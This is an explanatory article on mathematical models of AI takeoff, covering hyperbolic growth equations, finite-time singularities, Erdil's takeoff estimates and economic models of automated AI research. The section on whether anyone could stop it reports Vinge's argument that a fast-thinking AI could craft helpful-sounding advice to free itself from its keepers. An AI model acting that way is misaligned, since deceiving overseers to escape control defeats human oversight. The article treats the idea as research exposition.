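# Hyperbolic AI takeoff and the claim that runaway self-improvement is mathematically inevitable

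## What a hyperbolic curve is

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965: a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term also covers milder loops, which may speed up, hold a steady pace or fade, and in which people may still do most of the work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people have long disagreed about how much time that would take. Part of the dispute concerns a simple equation for the loop, under which capability reaches infinity on a date that anyone can compute in advance. Almost nobody expects a literal infinity, so the disagreement is over how long, and how far up, a real process would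 follow such a curve before something stopped it.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for some measure of AI capability and t for time. Many modellers start from

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. On the right, k is a constant that scales that speed, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. Doubling A doubles the speed of progress if p = 1, quadruples it if p = 2, and raises it by about 41 per cent if p = 0.5.

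In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) describes how capability, A, grows at different values of p. At p = 0, it grows linearly. Between 0 and 1, it grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially; at p = 0.5, for instance, A grows with the square of time. At p = 1, growth is exponential, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. A gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the percentage gain rises as A rises and A approaches infinity at a finite date. Every exponent above 1 has this result in this equation, but some other equations produce growth that outpaces every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

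The date comes out of a short derivation. For p above 1, gather the A terms on one side, which leaves A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from the start to time t:

A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p) = k(p−1)t

Rearranging for A gives

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) − k(p−1)t]^(−1/(p−1))

As time passes the bracket shrinks towards zero, and since the power outside it is negative, A grows without bound. The bracket reaches zero at

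t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

which is the finite-time singularity, the date at which the model's quantity becomes infinite. A larger k or a higher starting level brings it closer.

For example, if p = 2 and A₀ and k both equal 1, the solution is A = 1/(1−t), and t* = 1. Capability reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit before t = 1.

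An S-shaped, or logistic, curve follows the equation dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling. When A is far below K, the factor (1 − A/K) is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the factor falls toward zero and so does growth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives one reason knowledge might grow this way: the universe may hold a finite number of useful facts, which get harder to find as fewer remain. The table compares the three curves, all with k = 1 and a starting value of 1, and with a ceiling of 10 for the S-curve.

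| Time | Hyperbola (p = 2) | Exponential (p = 1) | S-curve (ceiling 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.875 | 8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | no value | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | no value | 148 | 9.4 |

At t = 0.5 the three are close enough that noisy measurements might not separate them.

The further p is above 1, the faster the doubling time shrinks. Each doubling takes 2^(−(p−1)) times as long as the one before, so the doubling time halves after every 1/(p−1) doublings. That is every doubling with p = 2, every second doubling with p = 1.5, and every tenth with p = 1.1. With p = 1.001, it takes a thousand doublings, which would multiply the starting level of capability by a number 302 digits long. No physical process can grow that much, so a real process that obeyed this equation would look exponential throughout, even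 though the equation has a singularity. Proving that p exceeds 1 is therefore not enough to show that anyone would ever notice an acceleration.

### Where the curve seems to turn

Strictly, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction of its bend, though people often use the term for the moment when a takeoff suddenly speeds up. The S-curve has an inflection point at half its ceiling, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. A pure hyperbola has no inflection point because it bends upward everywhere. Differentiating the growth equation once more gives k²pA^(2p−1), which is positive at every level of A.

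The apparent sudden turn in a hyperbolic curve comes from the scale of the chart. If A = 1/(1−t) is plotted with a vertical axis that stops at 100, the curve stays in the bottom tenth of the chart until t = 0.9. If the axis stops at 1,000, the same curve stays in the bottom tenth until t = 0.99.

David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, plotted world economic output since 10,000 BCE in three ways. On ordinary axes, the series looks like a hockey stick. He then spaced the vertical axis by factors of ten, which turns any exponential into a straight line, but the series still bent upward. When he also rescaled time so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 were equally far apart, the points lay close to a straight line, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions visible only as small deviations. A hyperbola is always straight on such axes, with a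 slope of −1/(p−1), provided time is counted back from the right t*. This dependence on t* is a weakness. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the end date for one population series, and all three captured the recent acceleration, with fits of varying quality.

### What the infinity means

Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". One is progress that literally becomes infinite in finite time, which he notes few people, if any, find plausible. Seventeen years later, Ord is also unsure that anyone in the field believes it. Modellers take the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop describing the world at some point before t*. Physicists have long read singularities in their own models the same way, as signs of behaviour that the model leaves out. Johansen and Sornette call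 singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime.

Sandberg describes an argument by some growth theorists that a believable law for the growth of knowledge must never give infinite knowledge in finite time, and must not have knowledge starting from zero at a finite date in the past. These conditions rule out exponents above 1 and below 1 respectively, leaving only p = 1, which is exponential growth. Sandberg objects that the argument requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time, which nobody asks of other models. An equation can describe the present and near future accurately even if it stops applying later.

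That reply seems right, and the exponential is the best evidence for it. Biologists use exponential growth to model populations that will eventually run short of food. The true equation has another term, for crowding, that is tiny at first but eventually dominates. Ord suggests that a hyperbola could fail in the same way, fitting closely until capability neared some upper bound and then increasingly badly.

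Such a fit could hold only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capability. If A = 1/(1−t) holds until A reaches a million, it breaks at t = 0.999999. In the last tenth of the interval before t*, the model will have been right while capability rose from 10 to 1,000,000, a range over which an exponential fitted to the early data would have been far too low. If the ceiling is 4 instead, the law breaks at t = 0.75, after only two doublings. The equation is the same in both cases and does not determine the ceiling, which has to be worked out from hardware, data, the limits of algorithms, or the time that experiments take.

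Although the infinity usually cannot be real, some measures can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some set of tasks, its mean time between failures would be infinite, but its reliability on those tasks would be only 100 per cent. It might still be poor at everything else. So a singularity in A may mean very little, depending on what A measures.

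### Erdil's model of takeoff

Ege Erdil put the equation to work in *Hyperbolic takeoff* (2022), an essay for the *AI Progress Essay Contest*, which the forecasting site Metaculus closed in April 2022. He wanted to know how long takeoff would last once artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, by which he means AI that can substitute for human effort. In his version A is the yearly output of AI systems, counted as a fraction of today's gross world product, and f is the amount that people spend on improving AI, in the same units. Before AGI, progress depends on human spending alone: dA/dt = kf^p. After AGI, the output of the AI systems joins in, and the equation becomes dA/dt = k(A+f)^p. (Erdil writes r for k, and B for p − 1.)

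The rate k sets the time scale. Its value changes if time is measured in seconds instead of years, but the shape of the curve stays the same. The exponent p has no units and determines how sharply growth accelerates. Erdil points out that a historian would still recover the same p if human history had run a thousand times faster. He therefore takes p from the history of the world economy and k from the AI industry. Using the historical p is the boldest step in the essay, because it assumes that AI systems improving AI would compound the way people and their ideas have. Erdil says only that the exponent might carry over.

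He takes p to be about 1.5, from Roodman's fit to world output. As a rough check, he supposes the economy was growing by 0.1 per cent a year in the year 1. The formula for t* then puts the singularity 1,000/(p−1) years later. An exponent of 2 would have put it around the year 1000, so exponents above 2 are hard to defend.

Erdil estimates k from round figures for the AI industry, taking revenue as $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment as about $100 billion. As fractions of gross world product, the revenue gain is 10^(−4) and the spending is 10^(−3). Dividing the gain by the spending raised to the power 1.5 gives k ≈ 3 per year, about sixty times his value for human civilisation. Erdil rightly calls this the slippery part of the exercise, because k depends on one year's revenue growth under a loose definition of AI, and t* is inversely proportional to k.

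With p = 1.5, k = 3 and a starting level of 1, the singularity arrives 1/(0.5 × 3) = 2/3 of a year, or eight months, after AGI. World output first doubles after about 70 days. A starting level of 1 means that the entire world economy turns to improving AI on the first day. Erdil himself calls this assumption fishy, because the prices of chips and everything else would soar. He thinks 10 to 20 per cent is nearer the limit. Using those shares of today's economy as the starting level delays the singularity to between eighteen months and a little over two years after AGI.

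Erdil then replaces the single values with probability distributions and gets a median of three months, with a quarter of the outcomes under one month and a quarter over a year. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* reported the median as the time from widespread deployment of AI to "a radical transformation", a fair example of how people interpret t* when they do not believe growth will actually become infinite. The three-month median depends heavily on the size of the economy when AGI arrives, for which his distribution has a central value of about ninety times today's. When he substitutes the earlier arrival that the Metaculus community expected, the median becomes one year and the upper quartile three years. He concludes that the later AGI comes, the faster takeoff should be, since a larger economy will be available to support it.

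All of this assumes that AGI switches on overnight. In the last part of the essay AI takes over the work by degrees:

dA/dt = k(f+A)^(ρp) × f^((1−ρ)p)

Here ρ rises towards 1 as AI becomes able to do more of the work of AI research. The exponent on the self-reinforcing part becomes ρp, and growth turns hyperbolic only once ρp exceeds 1. With p = 1.5, this happens when ρ exceeds 2/3, and below that value returns diminish.

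In most of Erdil's simulations, the approach of the singularity is visible a year or two ahead, with growth of 30 to 70 per cent in the year before it. He gives a 95 per cent chance that AGI will have a big effect on economic growth years before the singularity, and a 75 per cent chance that world output will double within an eight-year period before it first doubles within a two-year period. He gives a 50 per cent chance that takeoff will be slow by the test the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed, which requires output to double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a one-year period. Whether the simulations met that test depended on how quickly human spending and ρ rose, and he had too little data to estimate the path of ρ.

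## The case that runaway growth must come

Erdil gave odds on how takeoff would go, but some earlier writers were much surer. Good wrote in 1965 that the machine he imagined would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

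Arguments that runaway growth is inevitable tend to combine three claims that need separate support. The mathematical claim is that a certain equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The empirical claim is that AI progress will follow that equation, at least for long enough to matter. The political claim is that nobody will stop the process, or that nobody can. A page of algebra is enough to prove the mathematical claim for any growth exponent above 1, but algebra cannot show that AI will follow the equation or that governments will not intervene. Few people assert all three claims, and the writers most often cited for inevitability mostly argued for only one.

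### Good's argument

The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes up a few lines. With its missing steps filled in, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. (This is Good's definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
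4. Each new machine could in turn design a better one.
5. The gains do not shrink, and the steps do not lengthen, fast enough to stall the process.
6. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Good leaves steps 4 and 5 unstated, but his "unquestionably" depends on both. Step 3 is fairly secure, because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people ought to be able to improve on it. Applying the same reasoning to each new machine makes step 4 plausible, but it doesn't support step 5. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, for ever, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. If the gain stays at 10 per cent instead, fifty generations multiply capability by more than a hundred.

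The outcome also depends on the generation time, which is how long one pass through the loop takes. If each generation takes a year, steady gains of 10 per cent produce ordinary exponential growth. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation times keep shrinking, as the doubling times of a hyperbola do.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) imagines a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then a baby Newton for a little more. People would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow. A note defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that had occurred before in any science, but he did not claim that the growth would be infinite. He also allowed that machines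 might never match gifted people, and rated the absence of such a ceiling only "odds on". The essay already uses the word "unquestionably", but his certainty was about what would follow once the machine existed.

### The equations of Solomonoff and Moravec

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts numbers on the loop with a deliberately naive model of computer chips. Suppose chip speeds double every 18 months while human researchers think at a constant pace. Now suppose the researchers run on the chips. After the first 18 months they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. If the researchers speed up continuously, instead of waiting for the end of each doubling, chip speed becomes infinite after about 26 months.

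Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked out a fuller model, in which AI systems join the human computer scientists gradually and somebody has to pay for them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Spending on AI continues at a constant rate R. Then

dc/dt = Rx

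d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows by the amount of computing power the money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff sets the constant A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, so that the human community alone halves the price of computing every four years. Once machines have doubled the community, the price halves every two years.

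The second equation means that dx/dt = Acx. Since Rx equals dc/dt, this is the same as dx/dt = (A/R)c × dc/dt, which integrates to x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting that back into the first equation leaves

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large c this is the growth equation with p = 2, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. An R of 1 means spending enough each year to duplicate the whole human community at the starting price of computing. Solomonoff puts the infinity 4.62 years away in that case, 11.11 years with a tenth of the spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Within the model, spending less only delays the infinity, which is perhaps the best illustration of why the mathematics can make runaway growth seem inevitable.

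To turn this into a forecast, Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Matching the computer science community would take ten thousand times as much hardware, which would have cost $100 billion then but $100 million after forty years of falling prices. Spending $10 million a year from that point gives R = 0.1 and an infinity about 11 years later. Like later modellers, he took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the price of computing would keep falling, which would require technologies that nobody had yet discovered. His only basis for expecting them was "a faith based on performance of the past". He actually predicted that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

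In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examines how much of this depends on generous assumptions. He lets W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computing speed, and begins with V = e^W, so each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1 and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do. If computers produce the knowledge, dW/dt = V and V follows a hyperbola. If people and computers both contribute, dW/dt = 1 + V, and the curve looks like Moore's Law for a long time before it runs away.

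Moravec calls V = e^W, in which computing power (V) grows exponentially with knowledge (W), "surely too optimistic". Some advances, such as a better sorting method and a better circuit, do multiply each other's benefits, but much new knowledge merely makes old knowledge obsolete. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow only in proportion to knowledge, total computing power is V = W². With people still contributing, the solution is W = tan t, which is infinite at t = π/2. Growth falls back to an exponential only when V = W, which surprised Moravec because he had expected no runaway growth between W and W².

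In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec confirms that if dx/dt = x^p, any exponent p above 1 gives a singularity, however distant. He also found that dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) falls just short of one. Its solution, x = exp(e^t − 1), outgrows every ordinary exponential but is finite at every t. Squaring the term in brackets produces a singularity at t = 1.

Growth can therefore reach infinity in finite time even with much weaker speed-ups than those in Solomonoff's or Moravec's first models, though with an exponent barely above 1 it would look exponential in practice. But Moravec weakened only the benefit that computers get from knowledge. In every version from 1999, a given amount of computing produces new knowledge at the same rate however much is already known. If discoveries get harder to find, the growth exponent can drop to 1 or below.

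### Whether AI would follow the equations

Yudkowsky asks about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking an AI gets when it spends its thinking on better hardware or better algorithms. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the key number is how many further neutrons each neutron produces on average. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

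In the physicist Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times the size of the last, and output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction could not sustain itself without a small share of neutrons that arrive late. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by that factor, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and how long reinvestment takes. With the same return, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories would improve much more slowly than one that can rewrite its own code in an afternoon.

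Yudkowsky sketches three futures. If returns are poor, AI fizzles out. If they are slightly better than break-even, AI joins the wider economy and gradually speeds it up, a view he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. If they are large and quick, one system can get far ahead of everyone else. He argues for the third future, but doubts that growth would be even roughly hyperbolic before it hit physical limits.

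Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so if each improvement had been far harder to find than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. An AI that searches for its own improvements would get better at searching with each success, so it should improve faster and faster where evolution progressed at a steady pace. Yudkowsky expects any self-improving system either to get stuck, because it is too weak to find worthwhile improvements, or to break through and accelerate. He thinks the range in between is narrow.

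Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably intensified over time, so later improvements to the brain could have been harder to find even if they took no longer. But he argues that this could not have hidden much added difficulty. A mutation that improves fitness by a fraction s has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of size N. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. If improvements to the brain had come to offer only tiny benefits, most would have died out and the rest would have spread too slowly. He allows that mate choice might have given slightly cleverer individuals a reproductive advantage out of proportion to what their cleverness achieved.

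This is decent evidence against steeply falling returns on the way up to human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about returns above the human level, which the fossil record doesn't cover, and about AI research, which, unlike mutation, may have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky answers that it would be an odd coincidence if designing minds became sharply harder just past the human level. That would be odd, but a slow rise in difficulty over a far wider range than the hominid fossils cover could also stall self-improvement.

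The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his confidence on a trend he called the "law of accelerating returns". The archived Wikipedia article *Technological singularity* summarises it as an extension of Moore's Law to technology as a whole, with the speed of change increasing exponentially. Taken literally, this best-known forecast of a "singularity" doesn't need a mathematical singularity, because progress never becomes infinite in a finite time. If the speed of progress rises exponentially, so does its level. If the percentage growth rate rises exponentially, the result is a double exponential, like Moravec's borderline case.

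Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's Law continuing at the same pace after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied, off the cuff in 2001, that superintelligence would be the fuel that kept the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this gets cause and effect backwards. Engineers produce the trend, and engineers who thought a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so they would hardly need the usual 18 months to design the next chip. If he is right, Kurzweil's law underestimates progress once AI does the research, and its past regularity is a poor guide to what happens then.

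### Whether anyone could stop it

Vinge bases his case for inevitability on rivalry and offers no equation. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans such advances only ensures that "someone else will get them first". He expects restraints on the machines to fail as well. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers could, over years of its own time, devise helpful-sounding advice that would also set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, which would favour competitors who left the rules out.

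This is a good argument against one country acting alone. But Vinge also claims that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. His only support for that claim is the pull of competition, and a shared fear might lead rivals to agree on limits. His slogan also contains an "if", and he admits that the singularity might never happen. Single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off because nobody could automate the design work. Even an inevitable singularity might not be sudden. Vinge's notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* list books by Kurzweil and Moravec under "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years.

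In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers makes a conditional argument in three steps. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. That will lead to AI cleverer than any human, which he calls AI+. AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. Each step, and the conclusion, holds only "absent defeaters", which a critic writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, takes to mean anything that may get in the way. Prinz (2013), a philosopher responding to the paper, gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples, and concludes that AI++ is likely but "not quite inevitable". He also notes that Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each later one.

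A clause like this could make the argument trivial, since anything will happen unless something prevents it. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers (2012) limits the clause to certain specific defeating conditions. He also identifies the key issue as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the increases are percentages, the thesis adds a premise that Good left out, that gains don't shrink from one generation to the next. It doesn't specify how long each generation takes, so on its own it doesn't imply that intelligence becomes infinite at any date.

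Of these writers, only Vinge argues that nobody could stop the process. Good added a proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and in 1962 he wanted the United Nations to run it. Solomonoff thought people would be foolish to use a technology that machines could not explain to them. Yudkowsky deliberately leaves prevention out of his analysis to block a circular argument in which people say that a monitoring regime would prevent an explosion and then, when somebody doubts the regime, say that its failure doesn't matter because an explosion is impossible.

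## Why it may depend on a threshold

Runaway growth looks unavoidable in Solomonoff's and Moravec's models partly because discoveries in them never get harder to make. Economists who study innovation generally think discoveries do get harder. In their view, an AI that improves itself adds research effort but also uses up the easier improvements, so growth runs away only if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty. A modest change in either can determine whether growth explodes or fades.

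### Jones's equation for ideas

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described the growth of technology with the equation

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work and the time all researchers spend coordinating. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 62 per cent if λ = 0.7.

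The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, as they will if researchers find the easy ones first. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would add the same percentage to A every year. With β = 0.5, the percentage the team adds each year halves every time A quadruples.

A fixed number of researchers therefore can't keep technology growing even exponentially, because the growth exponent is 1 − β. Jones suggested that technology has still grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially too, which kept adding researchers. Dividing the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, which stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as L.

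### AI as the workforce

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains how recent models apply this equation to AI. A becomes algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a given capability. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people can. The number of them at work depends on the available computing power, C, and on how efficiently they run. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

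dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with

p = 1 + λ − β

When A rises, the workforce grows, which adds λ to the exponent. The rise also uses up easy ideas, which subtracts β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

Many economists describe the same threshold with a different number, the returns to research, r, which is how many times research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, r = λ/β. If L grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as L, while A grows λ/β times as fast, so A doubles λ/β times each time cumulative effort doubles.

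The threshold is r = 1 because each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much new effort as the one before. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* points out that progress accelerates only if each doubling nevertheless takes less time than the last. If output doubles exactly once while cumulative effort doubles, the AI workforce has doubled too, and the next doubling of effort takes just as long. If output more than doubles, the next doubling of effort comes sooner.

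Since p = 1 + β(r − 1), p is above 1 exactly when r is. But the two numbers are usually different, and writers use the letter r for both. Ord uses it for the exponent, called p here, while others use it for λ/β. Confusing them can change a forecast by a factor of two. If β = 0.5 and λ/β = 1.2, for example, the exponent is only 1.1, and the singularity is twice as far away as it would be with an exponent of 1.2 and the same starting growth rate.

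In terms of this formula, Solomonoff assumed λ = 1 and β = 0, which gives p = 2. With β = 0, any positive λ produces a singularity, however much the researchers duplicate each other's work.

Ord notes that a model like this describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence, because the AI researchers grow in number but don't get cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence, and the best strategy would presumably combine the two. That seems fair, though it leaves open how much extra intelligence would help.

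### A worked example

Suppose algorithmic efficiency is growing at a continuously compounded rate of 1.1 a year when AI systems take over the research. If that rate held steady, efficiency would triple every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about that pace for pretraining, the main stage in training a language model.

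If g is the starting growth rate, the formula for the date of the singularity simplifies to t* = 1/(g(p − 1)). With g = 1.1, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, p is 1.2 and t* is 1/(1.1 × 0.2), or about 4.5 years. If λ is 0.4 instead, p is 0.9 and there is no singularity. Efficiency then grows as (1 + 0.11t)^10, and its growth rate halves after about nine years and keeps falling.

The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting level for four values of λ. In every case, β is 0.5 and the starting growth rate is 1.1.

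| Year | λ = 0.4 (p = 0.9) | λ = 0.5 (p = 1) | λ = 0.6 (p = 1.1) | λ = 0.7 (p = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 17 | 27 | 55 | 220 |
| 4 | 38 | 81 | 330 | 40,000 |
| 4.5 | 56 | 141 | 927 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,700 | 60,000 | no value | no value |

After a year, the fastest case is only about a fifth ahead of the slowest. Even in the fading case, efficiency rises 1,700-fold in ten years.

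Closer to the threshold, λ = 0.51 produces a singularity after 91 years, while λ = 0.49 never produces one. Yet in the first ten years, efficiency rises about 115,000-fold with λ = 0.51 and 34,000-fold with λ = 0.49, a small gap compared with the growth in either case. Over any period that people could plan for, the distance between λ and β matters more than which is larger.

Computing power (C) affects the speed of growth but not the exponent. If λ = 0.7, doubling C once at the start raises the growth rate by 62 per cent and brings the singularity forward from 4.5 years to 2.8. If λ = 0.4, it raises the growth rate by 32 per cent, but growth still fades.

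If computing power keeps growing, the growth rate of efficiency below the threshold instead settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing power. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8 and the multiple is 4, so computing power that grew at 20 per cent a year would sustain efficiency growth of 80 per cent. If human researchers did all the work and their numbers grew at 20 per cent, efficiency would grow at only 16 per cent. A feedback loop below the threshold can therefore still make progress several times faster, and the multiple rises without limit as r approaches 1.

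### Several loops at once

AI progress depends on more than one kind of feedback. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change that a 1 per cent change in the first quantity causes in the second. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent, the strength of that loop is 0.4.

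The next step is to add up the strengths of the loops and compare the total with 1. In Jones's equation with AI labour, one loop is the direct effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones, with a strength of 1 − β. The other runs from efficiency to the number of AI researchers and back to efficiency, with a strength of 1 × λ. The total is 1 + λ − β, which is p again.

If the total is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, even without extra people or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. That is a stronger condition because elasticities can change, so a total above 1 today may later fall below 1 and produce only a growth spurt.

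A single sum is enough if efficiency is the only thing that accumulates. If other inputs, such as better chips, also accumulate, each can speed up the others, and the calculation needs a table of elasticities. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| | If software improves by 1% | If hardware improves by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress speeds up by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Hardware progress speeds up by | 0.3% | 0.8% |

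If hardware stopped improving, software's growth rate would fall, because 0.8 is below 1. The same would happen to hardware if software stopped improving. But when both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per cent. That is more than the technologies improved, so both growth rates rise. This 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. In general, there is some mix of improvements for which progress in every input speeds up by the same multiple of that input's improvement. The dominant eigenvalue is that multiple, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

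If two inputs would each fade alone, growth accelerates if the product of their cross-effects is greater than the product of their shortfalls from 1. Here the first product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the second is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so growth accelerates. If the cross-effects were 0.1 instead, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and both inputs would fade.

The eigenvalue condition comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Their model connects fields of research in a network, so that research and automation in one field make research in others more productive. Diminishing returns slow progress in each field. Technological feedback between fields counteracts this, as does economic feedback, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes "explosive",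 meaning super-exponential, if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns.

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and takes over just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. In the model, then, software research can pass the threshold with a little help from progress elsewhere, such as in chip design. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years are not a forecast from today.

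The economic loops can also make up a shortfall. Cunningham and colleagues work out a version of the condition in which three terms must add up to more than 1. Suppose the loop through better algorithms contributes 0.8 after diminishing returns. Suppose also that a 1 per cent gain in capabilities raises output by 0.2 per cent, and that output pays for more training computation and data. If 1 per cent more of both makes AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, this adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Output also pays for computers that run AI researchers and their experiments. If that adds another 0.2, the total is 1.1.

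"Output" in this condition can be the revenue of a single AI company, so the economic loops could strengthen while national economies looked much the same. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop through algorithms.

The economic loops also need AI that is useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Algorithms are comparatively easy to test, so AI systems might become superhuman at improving them while remaining mediocre at work where success is hard to check. Efficiency could then pass its threshold without a matching acceleration in the economy. Broad capabilities would also accelerate only if the benefit they get from each further gain in efficiency did not shrink too quickly.

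### How much automation it takes

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) began this line of work. It distinguishes two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. This happens in the paper's model when machines do all the work of producing goods and technology keeps improving at a steady rate. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. This happens in the model when machines do all the work of producing ideas and β is below 1, which is the condition λ > β with λ set to 1.

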